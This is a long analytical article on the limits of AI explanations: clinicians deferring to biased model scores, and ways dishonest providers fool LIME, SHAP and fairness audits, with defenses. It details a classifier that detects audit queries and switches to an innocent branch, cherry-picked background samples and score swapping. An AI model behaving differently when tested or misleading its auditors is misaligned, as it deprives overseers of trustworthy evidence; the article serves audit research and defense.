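Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged to be free of it. This fits the models' design, since each model reported a disease across a whole class of patients and the clinicians largely accepted these diagnoses.

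In their registered hypothesis, the researchers had expected explanations to partly restore accuracy, and they had made the maps easy to read for this purpose. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that these maps highlighted only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

### A failure without an attacker

The heat maps in this study were genuine and showed the model's bias, but the clinicians did not act on what they saw. Saliency-map attacks, by contrast, break the link between a model and its explanation. Defenses against those attacks, such as smoothing the network or certifying the map's pixels, would not have changed the outcome because they only make the map more stable. A provider with a biased model may therefore not need to hide the bias from a reviewer who sees one case at a time.

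The result also bears on US Food and Drug Administration policy. According to the University of Michigan, the agency has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This review protects patients only if clinicians recognise when the model's reasoning is bad and then overrule its score.

The Michigan study is close to the test for warranted trust that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed. The model got visibly worse, but clinicians still relied on it enough that their accuracy fell well below what they achieved alone.

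### Why the clinicians followed the score

Heat maps may be a poor way to convey this kind of fault because they mark a place and leave the reader to work out the reason. Bright collarbones could mean that the model is estimating age, but a busy clinician might take them for noise in the map. A sentence such as "this score depends mainly on the patient's age" would have left less to infer, but the study did not test one. Each clinician also saw at most three biased cases. Someone who looked through a hundred maps would notice the same bones lighting up repeatedly, which is one reason to look for such faults before a hospital starts using the model, as Jabbour recommends.

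The clinicians also had little preparation. Two thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie, and none were radiologists. Sjoding hopes that specific training will help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed erroneous advice, but says the evidence of such harm comes from single or design-limited studies. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions, even with numerical details added. The experimenters had designed these explanations by hand.

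Vignettes are another weakness, though it is hard to say which way they distort the result. With a real patient, a clinician has more reason to be careful but less time. In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera and co-authors expected time pressure to make such errors worse. But Ud Din and colleagues also describe a real emergency department where 45 physicians received AI predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. If clinicians ignore both the predictions and the heat maps in practice, the survey may overstate how much a biased model would sway them.

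The remaining explanation is deference to the score itself, often called automation bias. The best evidence for it comes from a follow-up by largely the same team, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The team asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with the same condition. After three cases without AI, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's scores in six more. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few of the right ones. The results below cover the diseases for which the model's score was potentially harmful.

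| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The first column gives errors as a share of patients who did not need the treatment, and the second as a share of those who did. Removing the wrong score brought unneeded treatments back to their level without AI, so the score had caused the extra ones. Missed treatments stayed high. Clinicians apparently took a missing score as a hint that the disease was absent, although they had first had to confirm that it did not mean this. If people draw conclusions from a missing score, they are unlikely to disregard a score of 90 because the heat map highlights some bones.

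Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before lost 9 points of accuracy when they saw the wrong scores, compared with 12 for the others. This exploratory comparison doesn't suggest that familiarity alone solves the problem. Withholding wrong scores is also harder in practice than in the study, where the team already knew the right diagnoses.

Deference explains the results better than the other readings do, because the harm appeared without heat maps and barely changed when they were added. Accuracy figures can't distinguish clinicians who overlooked the bones from those who noticed them and followed the score anyway. Some evidence comes from *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, in which doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, with AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe. Ud Din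 and colleagues found that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. At least some of the failure may therefore happen before clinicians weigh the explanation.

### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly the reverse experiment, which a Chinese team ran with a working model and false explanations. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that most influenced each dose. Eight clinicians, four of them with only one to three years of experience, set doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart: alone, with the recommended dose, and with the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the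 reference doses.

The average error fell from 1.14 units when clinicians worked alone to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 was not significant. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49. Among the senior clinicians, the explanation made little difference to accuracy but significantly increased confidence.

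For ten cases, the team then replaced the genuine explanations with faulty ones by shuffling the factors and their contributions. A rise in blood sugar, for instance, could appear as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the resulting statements would make sense even in a rare clinical situation. Nobody told the clinicians about the change, and the recommended doses still came from the same model.

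The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and the junior clinicians were the most susceptible. He and colleagues conclude that poor explanations can do harm. Their evidence is thin because the study had only eight clinicians and ten cases, ran the rounds in a fixed order, and reported no effect size for this comparison. The benefit score also combines accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who recognized that an explanation was nonsense and became less sure could lower the score, even though doubt would be the right reaction.

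The Shanghai study suggests that clinicians take in the content of an explanation, at least when it is a list of named factors. False reasons attached to a working model seem to have disturbed their decisions, whereas honest heat maps of a biased model did little to protect clinicians in the Michigan study. If both results hold up, an attacker could gain from falsifying explanations even where honest ones offer little protection. But the two experiments differ in task, format and size, and neither tested the other's condition.

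### Explanations that did help doctors resist wrong answers

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 medical imaging studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Increased trust does not help when the model is wrong, and only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

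In one of the two studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on deliberately misclassified cases, whichever explanation they saw. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer cases became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. The study with mixed results had only six participants, whose confidence rose for both correct and incorrect predictions. Colour-coded saliency maps made no difference to the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists.

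In both successful studies, doctors compared evidence or cases. One team gave ten clinicians explanations with evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely. Another team showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think these formats work because clinicians have to weigh alternatives, whereas they can look at a highlighted region passively. That is plausible, but the samples are very small, and the review rates most studies in this field as having a high risk of bias.

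None of the trials described here found that ordinary heat maps help clinicians catch a faulty model. The two encouraging studies concern wrong answers in individual cases. A bias against everyone over 80 is easier to find by testing the model on many patients of different ages, which an auditor should do.

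## A discriminatory classifier that looks neutral to LIME and SHAP

A dishonest provider can deceive an auditor who relies on LIME or SHAP, even if the auditor tests the model on many people. Both methods run artificial cases through the model, and these cases differ from the records of real people. Slack and colleagues used this difference to build a model that decides by race alone, while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to something harmless. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the scandal over cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut emissions only during them.

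### How a model can recognise an audit

LIME adds random noise to every feature of a record. A 24-year-old defendant with one previous offence might become 31.7 years old with −0.4 previous offences. SHAP fills in values from the background data, so each value may look realistic while the combination does not. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a large house with the price of a small one.

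When Slack and colleagues plotted real records and LIME's noisy copies in two dimensions, the two groups had visibly different shapes. An ordinary classifier can learn to tell them apart. The provider makes altered copies of its own records, labels the originals as real and the copies as artificial, and trains a detector on both. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees for this. The model that the provider deploys is then

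$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classifies } x \text{ as real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if it classifies } x \text{ as artificial}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased classifier and $\psi$ is one that does not use the sensitive feature. The provider needs a good guess about the explanation method, but does not need to know when the audit will happen or which people the auditor will pick.

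### One defendant, two branches

One of the datasets describes defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica collected it to investigate COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Slack and colleagues wrote their own biased classifier rather than testing COMPAS. It labels every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Their innocent classifier uses only a decoy, a column of random zeros and ones that they added to the data.

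Consider a Black defendant whose decoy value is 0. The court submits the real record, the detector classifies it as real, and the biased branch returns "high risk" because of the defendant's race. The judge then asks for an explanation. LIME makes thousands of noisy copies of the record, the detector classifies nearly all of them as artificial, and the innocent branch labels them by their decoy values. Changing race in these copies makes no difference to the output, so LIME gives all the credit to the decoy. Slack and colleagues published the coefficients for one such record:

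| Feature | Biased classifier alone | Deployed model with both branches |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| Decoy | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Average of the other features | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The sign of a weight depends on how the data code race and risk, so only its size matters here. In LIME's explanation, all the weight has moved from race to a random number, although the decision about the defendant still depends on race. LIME works as designed, so a proof that the provider ran it correctly would not expose the trick.

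An auditor who compared LIME's linear prediction with the model's actual decision would probably notice this crude version, because the biased rule and a random decoy disagree for about half of all defendants. For example, a decoy value of 0 implies low risk, but the model returned "high risk" for a defendant with that value. A provider could reduce the mismatch by choosing a decoy that correlates with race.

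### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues built the attack on 90% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Besides the COMPAS data, they used Communities and Crime, which covers violent crime in US communities, and German Credit, which covers loan applicants. For German Credit, the decoy was a feature already in the data, the loan rate as a percentage of income, which a loan officer would consider a legitimate reason for a decision.

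The table shows how often the attack kept the sensitive feature from ranking first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the purely biased classifier on real records.

| Dataset | Biased rule uses | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Match with biased rule (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
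| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 applicants) | gender | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

With two decoys, the innocent branch returns "high risk" when exactly one of them equals 1. LIME then ranked the decoys first and second for nearly every record. SHAP was harder to fool because its contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If no single feature accounts for that whole difference, SHAP spreads it over several, and race sometimes still ranks first.

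The models built to fool LIME matched the biased classifier on 100% of real records in all three datasets. Those built to fool SHAP matched it less often, and so discriminated less consistently, because the detector sometimes mistook a real person for an artificial case and used the innocent branch. The random decoy in that branch gives the same answer as the biased rule about half the time, so the share of real cases sent to the wrong branch should be about twice the mismatch rate, or 18% for COMPAS and 50% for Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured the share directly in their own version of the COMPAS attack on SHAP. They found that the biased branch handled 80 to 82% of real defendants, which fits the estimate.

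Slack and colleagues also tested how accurate the detector must be to fool LIME and SHAP. They rated detectors by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are artificial with the share of artificial cases that the detector flags; 1 is perfect. On the COMPAS data, LIME mostly ranked race as the most important feature until the detector's score reached about 0.8, and then failed abruptly. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

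A provider can easily build a detector accurate enough to fool LIME. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) repeated the attack on the same datasets and found that the detector was 99% accurate on LIME's copies and 71 to 85% accurate on SHAP's. Changing LIME's distance measure or neighbourhood size did not stop the attack, nor did using 5 or 15 background cases in SHAP instead of 10. However, a model built to fool LIME failed against SHAP, and one built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

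### Comparing outcomes by group

The simplest check on these models is to compare their decisions by race, which requires no explanation from LIME or SHAP. In the LIME attack, the model labels every Black defendant "high risk" and every other defendant "low risk", so an auditor who has the decisions and the defendants' race would find high-risk rates of 100% and 0%. In the SHAP attack on the COMPAS data, the rates would be about 91% and 9% if the detector errs equally often for both groups. No auditor who saw these rates would approve either model. The experiment therefore shows that an innocent explanation from LIME or SHAP is no evidence that a model ignores race, but not that such a model can escape detection.

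Real disputes usually concern smaller differences. Suppose a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and says the gap comes from income. The approval rates alone can't show whether this is true, so the auditor may turn to SHAP. The attack would do the most damage here, because the bank could choose income as its decoy, and the explanations would then support the bank's claim. The auditor could instead compare Black and white applicants with similar incomes and debts, but this requires many records.

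The auditor also needs to know each applicant's race. If the bank has not recorded it, the auditor may have to guess from surnames or addresses, and wrong guesses shrink the measured gap. If two groups are the same size and the guesses are right for 80% of each, a true gap of 15 points is measured as 9 points.

If the bank's model uses postcodes as a proxy for race, an auditor with records of applicants' race can still find the gap, but the bank can defend postcodes as a measure of local property values. If race is missing and the auditor guesses it from postcodes, any model that treats postcodes differently will appear to treat the races differently. The auditor also cannot find out how Black and white applicants from the same postcode fared.

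Finally, the decisions the auditor counts must be the ones customers receive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines a provider that recognises the audit set and returns false decisions for it. The provider needs to change only a few decisions. The number grows in proportion to the unfairness it wants to hide and to the size of the smallest protected group in the audit. If that group has 100 people and an approval rate 15 points too low, changing 15 refusals to approvals closes the gap. With 400 people, it would take 60 changes.

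One safeguard is to obtain some decisions independently, for example through the provider's public interface or from customers, and compare them with the answers the provider gives the auditor. The 2026 paper also proposes a protocol that prevents the provider from tailoring its changes to the audit set. A provider can also manipulate an audit by choosing which records the auditor sees, without changing the model or its decisions.

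### Artificial cases that look real

The attack works only if the detector can recognise artificial cases, so several teams have tried to make these cases more realistic. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) was an early attempt for LIME. Baniecki and Biecek list later ones, including a version of SHAP that draws on people similar to the person whose case is being explained and a version of LIME that stays within limits set by the user. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that this version of LIME needs someone who knows the field to write rules by hand.

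A provider that knows about the new sampling can train its detector on the new artificial cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested their best generator, TreeEnsemble, first against the original attack and then against a provider that had the same generator. TreeEnsemble uses a set of random decision trees to learn from the real data and create records in which related features tend to fit together. The table shows how often the sensitive feature came first in the explanation when the attack used one decoy.

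| Method and dataset | Old sampling, original attack | New sampling, original attack | New sampling, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |

The new LIME withstood the adapted attack on two of the datasets, probably because it uses complete generated records. The new SHAP still pastes generated values into a real record, and the mixture can look odd. Both failed on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think this is because many of its features are shares of one total, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents. The detector can learn that these shares must add up to the total, but the generator does not.

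On the COMPAS data, SHAP put race at the top of only 20% of explanations, but the provider's detector had also become so unsure that the biased branch handled only 43% of real defendants. The gap between the groups would then be roughly 43 points instead of 100, which is still very large and easy to find by counting outcomes. A judge who reads one explanation will probably not see race at the top, but an auditor who reads several hundred will see it there repeatedly. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that even a few such cases should be enough to raise the alarm.

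Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by mixing the record being explained with values from real people in the training data. Unmodified, IME ranked race first for 74 to 95% of COMPAS defendants in the one-decoy attacks, including those that used better generators. On Communities and Crime, the original attack reduced this to 8%. They recommend IME for sensitive uses, but the choice depends on the data.

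Realistic sampling has drawbacks even when the provider is honest. It considerably changed LIME's explanations of ordinary models, though it hardly changed SHAP's. The auditor also needs good data to train the generator, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the artificial cases but look for the switch between the two branches. The auditor collects realistic records, runs the model on them, and checks whether the model's answer for each artificial case agrees with its answers for the most similar of these records. If the model rates nearly all the similar defendants high-risk but the artificial one low-risk, the answer is suspicious. Many such answers suggest that the model has a second branch. The program can also discard the suspicious cases and generate new ones until it has enough for an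 explanation. On the COMPAS data, this brought race back to the top of the explanations.

Carmichael and Scheirer's test detected every attack without a false alarm when the alarm threshold was set correctly. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because a model without the attack scored 0.11 on the COMPAS data and one with the attack scored 0.12 on Communities and Crime. An auditor with a new dataset would not know where to set it. Carmichael and Scheirer also tested only the original attack. A provider who knew about their test might use the innocent branch only for artificial cases far from any real record, where a disagreement is harder to establish. But LIME gives distant cases little weight, so this would probably hide less of the discrimination.

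### Multiplying LIME's answer by SHAP's

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines LIME and SHAP because they fail differently as the detector improves. LIME withstands mediocre detectors and then fails suddenly, while SHAP weakens earlier but more gradually. SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On the COMPAS data, it identified the biased feature with accuracy above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which accuracy declined gradually.

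Multiplying LIME and SHAP values is of limited help because a zero from either method makes the product zero. In the published example, the attack reduced LIME's value for race to zero. A provider who completely fools LIME therefore also removes race from the combined explanation, and the 99% accuracy that Carmichael and Scheirer measured suggests that this is easy. If SHAP is not fooled, the decoy's product will also be close to zero, and an auditor might at least notice that no feature seems to matter. Multiplying also loses the direction of an effect, since two negative values give a positive product.

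Nobody had built a detector to fool SHLIME itself. Chauhan and colleagues tested it against detectors made to fool LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. A provider who knew about SHLIME could train a detector on both LIME's and SHAP's artificial cases. Until someone tests that, the results only show that SHLIME does better against attacks designed for other methods.

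### Explaining past decisions without new questions

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, do without artificial cases altogether. By default, LIME runs the model 5,000 more times for each explanation and SHAP 500 times. Rule of Thumb needs only a set of real records and the decisions that the model has already made about them. It looks for a score for each feature such that, whichever set of features $J$ is known, the scores add up to a good estimate of the model's decision $C(x)$:

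$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)$$

$G$ is the starting estimate when nothing is known about the person, and $f_j(x_j)$ is how much learning the value of feature $j$ should change it. For yes-or-no decisions, $F$ converts the total into a probability. During training, the program hides a random selection of features each time, so it learns to make a rough estimate from whatever remains.

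For the COMPAS attack, the method shows that a defendant's race determines the decision and that the decoy provides almost no information about the decision. The classifier's innocent branch has little influence because it rarely processes real people's data. Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments, testing five combinations of dataset and decoys with one model built to fool LIME and another built to fool SHAP. The figures show how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first.

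| Dataset and decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, one | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS, two | 0.3% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0% | 89.5% | 4% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, two | 0% | 91% | 1% | 90% |

These are the best results of any response to the attack, and they include the dataset on which realistic sampling failed. However, the attack was designed to fool methods that use artificial cases, so Rule of Thumb was bound to do well. When a classifier uses only race, Rule of Thumb does much the same thing as an auditor who counts decisions by group, and it needs the same data.

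Rule of Thumb improves on simple counting by considering many features together, including ones the model never received. Rawal and colleagues added race, gender and political orientation to their analysis of a résumé filter that had seen only the résumé text, and found that all three had negligible importance. An auditor could use the same approach to find out whether race predicts the decisions of a model that relies on postcodes. But Rule of Thumb measures what predicts a decision, not what caused it, so it cannot determine whether the model used race or something correlated with it.

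It also suits auditors with limited access. According to Rawal and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to the datasets of high-risk systems but does not normally let them test those systems on new cases.

A provider who expects an audit with Rule of Thumb has at least two ways to adapt. It can falsify the past decisions it hands over, which the auditor can detect only by getting some of the real decisions from another source. It can also discriminate in a way that a sum of separate scores cannot represent. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and half of each group is under 30. The bank approves half of the white applicants at every age, refuses all Black applicants under 30 and approves all other Black applicants. Approval is then 50% for both races, and Rule of Thumb would give race a score of about zero.

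An auditor who counted approvals only by race would also miss this. It would be obvious if they thought to count approvals by race and age together. SHAP could also reveal the role of race because it tests combinations of features, but only if the bank's model treats artificial applicants the same way as real ones.

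## Choosing the comparison data to change a SHAP audit

SHAP can understate the role of race or gender even when a model treats artificial applicants exactly like real ones. Every SHAP value depends on the background data, so a company that supplies those data can choose them to make race or gender seem less important.

In a linear model, a company can shrink a feature's SHAP value just by moving the background average closer to the applicant's value. Suppose a lender's risk score adds 1 point for Black applicants and nothing for anyone else. If 20% of the people in the background data are Black, the SHAP value of race for a Black applicant (weight times distance from the average) is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. If the lender raises that share to 80%, the value drops to 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2, although the model still adds the same point. An auditor who knows roughly what share of the lender's customers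 are Black would notice this at once. Laberge and colleagues showed how a company can shrink the value less conspicuously.

### Splitting the gap between two groups

In their scenario, the auditor has the model's scores for everyone and finds that women score lower than men on average. The company answers that legitimate features explain the gap. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to explain the women's scores with men as the background, and averages over all pairs:

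$$\Phi_i=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{x\in S_0}\sum_{z\in S_1}\phi_i(f,x,z)$$

Here $S_0$ is a sample of $M$ women, $S_1$ is a sample of $M$ men, and $\phi_i(f,x,z)$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ when the program compares woman $x$ with man $z$ alone. The average SHAP values of all features add up to the gap between the two samples' average model outputs. If gender accounts for most of that gap, the company may not use the model. The company selects both samples and shares full records only for the people in them.

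The linear trick fails here because everyone in the background data is a man, so a linear model gives gender the same credit whichever men the company picks. The choice of men changes gender's credit only if the features interact. For example, a lender might approve everyone with a high income and men with a middle income, but refuse a woman with a middle income. She differs from an approved man with a middle income only in gender, so gender gets all the credit for the refusal. If she is compared with an approved man with a high income, she differs in both gender and income. Neither difference alone would have led to a refusal, so SHAP gives gender half the credit. If half of the approved men have middle incomes, an honest sample of them gives gender about 75% of the credit. A sample of only high-income men lowers that to 50%, even though the model gives the men in both samples the same scores.

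### Picking men with the right scores

A company could simply draw many random samples and submit the most flattering one, but this achieves little because large random samples all give similar results. Laberge and colleagues instead have the company calculate, for every man $z_j$ in its records, the attribution $\Phi_s(z_j)$ that gender would get if he were the only comparison. The company then gives each man a probability $\omega_j$ of entering the sample by solving

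$$\min_{\omega}\;\beta\sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j)+\lambda\,W(B,B_\omega)$$

The factor $\beta$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes the first term positive at the start. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the scores would have to move to turn the distribution for all men, $B$, into the weighted one, $B_\omega$. Lowering $\lambda$ hides more of gender's role but makes the sample easier to detect, because it can differ more from an honest one. The company tries a range of $\lambda$ values, and for each one it draws 100 samples and runs the auditor's tests on them. It keeps the weights that shrink gender's attribution most among those for which fewer than 10% of the samples fail. The women's sample remains an honest random draw.

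The auditor runs two tests on the women's scores and the same two on the men's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of scores in the submitted sample with that in a random draw from the full list, and the Wald test compares the sample's average score with the average for the whole group. The auditor flags the sample if any of the four results would arise by chance less than 1.25% of the time. On honest samples, this produced false alarms in 3.8 to 5.0% of trials.

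Both tests examine only scores, because the auditor has nothing else for the whole population. The attack keeps the scores in the comparison data close to those of the whole population, so in the lender example, the tests would miss the absence of middle-income men.

### Four datasets and 46 attacks

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with 200 people in each sample.

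| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Median fall in its attribution |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,150 defendants) | race | about 90% |
| Marketing (41,175 bank customers) | age | about 90% |
| Adult Income (48,842 people) | gender | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | share of white residents | about 50% |

The tests consistently failed to detect the attack, which uses only genuine records. In one case, on the Adult Income data, it moved gender from the largest negative attribution to the sixth. An earlier method by Baniecki and Biecek, which alters the background records, reduced gender's attribution on the same data by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. On the Marketing dataset and the Communities and Crime dataset, the tests soon detected this earlier method, probably because its altered records describe unrealistic people.

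Choosing the comparison data to hide gender's influence still leaves traces, because the attributions must add up to the gap and any amount removed from gender's attribution has to appear under other features. In the Adult Income data, marital status and family relationship partly reveal a person's gender. When Laberge and colleagues tried to hide the influence of all three features in preliminary tests, two of the attributions shrank considerably, but the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. An auditor who adds up the attributions of gender and its close proxies would therefore be harder to mislead.

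The auditor can also query the model freely, so they can change only the gender in the sampled women's records and see whether the scores change. This check needs no background data. The lender's model would approve the refused woman if her record listed her as a man, whichever men the lender had submitted. A two-branch classifier could defeat the check by recognising the altered records, but here the lender has left its model intact. The check would miss discrimination through proxies for gender.

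### Comparing the sample with the full records

The idea of a disguised sample comes from Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara's *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019). They considered a company that publishes selected decisions to make its treatment of two groups look equal. In one test, they picked 2,000 of 4,000 COMPAS records so that Black and white defendants had similar rates of middle or high risk scores. At the best setting, the selected defendants' characteristics matched a separate reference set as closely as a random sample's would have.

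A supervisor with all the records and decisions can detect manipulated samples much better. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) gave a hypothetical authority this access and seven statistical tests. Of 10,000 samples drawn from the Adult Income data with the 2019 method, only five passed all seven tests.

Lafargue and colleagues then designed better attacks. They measured fairness as the rate of positive decisions in the less favoured group divided by the rate in the other group. Regulators often require a ratio of at least 0.8. The table shows the highest ratio that any method reached without failing a test when the company submitted 10% or 20% of its records.

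| Prediction task | True ratio | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no gain |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Larger samples made cheating harder, but on three of the seven tasks the company could still reach 0.8 with a 20% sample. Two of these had started fairly close to the threshold. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few people changes the ratio a lot. These are worst cases, since the company knows the tests and can keep drawing samples until one passes. The results also concern decision rates rather than SHAP values. Still, tests on full records could reveal the lender's missing middle-income men, which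 tests on scores cannot.

### Giving one person's score to another

*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes attacks that alter fairness measures and SHAP values together. The attacker could be a firm that distributes the model or someone who controls the reporting software. The attacker needs the model's scores and each individual's gender, but no access to the model's internals or training data. The attack ranks everyone by score and works down the list. Wherever a woman is directly above a man, it swaps their scores with a set probability, and it repeats the pass several times. A second version also swaps people who are a few places apart. The list contains the same scores afterwards, but some belong to different people.

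*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) explains why SHAP can fail to detect this. SHAP averages the model's scores over batches of artificial cases, and swapping scores within a batch leaves the average unchanged. If a woman scores 0.8 and a man 0.4, the average is 0.6 before and after the swap. But the attributions must add up to the score each person receives. In a linear model, gender's attribution therefore equals the change in that person's score, here −0.4 for the woman. Small swaps between neighbours affect the attributions much less. On German Credit data, Yuan and Dasgupta found that gender ranked first for 67% of applicants when the attack covered everyone, but for 1.7% when it covered the top 15% of the list.

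The evidence in *The Unseen Hand* is thin. Its datasets contain 520 patients and 1,000 loan applicants, and only a fifth of each was used for testing. With logistic regression on the diabetes data, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell from 47 percentage points to 1 in the best setting. Khan and Khan report that gender's SHAP value was effectively zero after the attacks, but show this only for the diabetes data. With a neural network on the credit data, the gap started at 6 points and grew in five of six settings, to as much as 14. The results differ because the algorithm always moves men up, which narrows the gap if women began with the higher scores and widens it if men did. These results do not support the claim that the attacks consistently push fairness measures towards their ideal values.

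An auditor could also expose many such swaps by submitting the same loan application once alone and once with others, since an ordinary loan model would give it the same score both times. Yuan and Dasgupta note that queries made one at a time force the attacker to keep track of earlier cases. They expect consistency checks to work less well for rankings and for models that keep learning, where scores may change for legitimate reasons.

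If the swaps occur only in the reporting software, customers still receive the original decisions, and the auditor can look for mismatches between those and the reported ones. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* proposes finding them by mixing in check cases whose true answers the auditor knows and which the provider can't tell apart from the rest. If 20 of 1,000 cases are check cases and the provider changes 60 of the 1,000 answers at random, the auditor has about a 71% chance of catching at least one change.

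### Who draws the sample

The most direct remedy for a sample selected by the company is to have the auditor draw it instead. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the auditor already has a list of everyone's scores and could pick 200 men from it at random. The company would have to number its records and hand over the ones the auditor chose, but it would disclose no more records than before. Lafargue and colleagues also want auditors to be able to see the full dataset or request more samples, which would be a greater burden on a company with confidential records.

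Random selection fails if the company can change a record after learning that the auditor picked it. The lender could replace a middle-income man with a high-income man who has the same score. To prevent this, the company must commit to the full data before the draw, for example by depositing a copy with a third party. Cryptography can do the same without revealing the data, much as *ExpProof* (2025) binds a bank to its model's weights before customers ask for explanations. A commitment shows that the records have not changed since it was made, but they may have been incomplete from the start, so the auditor would still need to compare them with an outside source, such as the number of loans in the company's accounts.

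A regulator could instead choose one reference group in advance and use it as the background data for every lender. Each lender would have to run its model on these people, so their records would need to include every feature the model uses. The group would also have to resemble the lender's customers, or the SHAP values wouldn't explain how an applicant's score differs from the average for those customers. A lender that knew the exact records before submitting its model could adjust the model to give gender a small attribution against them. It would be safer for the regulator to publish only the rule for selecting the group and choose the people after the lender has submitted its model.

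None of these remedies controls how the company prepares the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) left a model unchanged and gave SHAP age in 12 ranges instead of exact years. For one person, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. In data on public health insurance, putting Black and white people in one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero, yet 98% of the explanations still added up to the model's original decision. Grouping ages or categories is routine, so it attracts less suspicion than a selected sample. An auditor therefore needs the original values and the code that transforms them, which companies may be reluctant to disclose.

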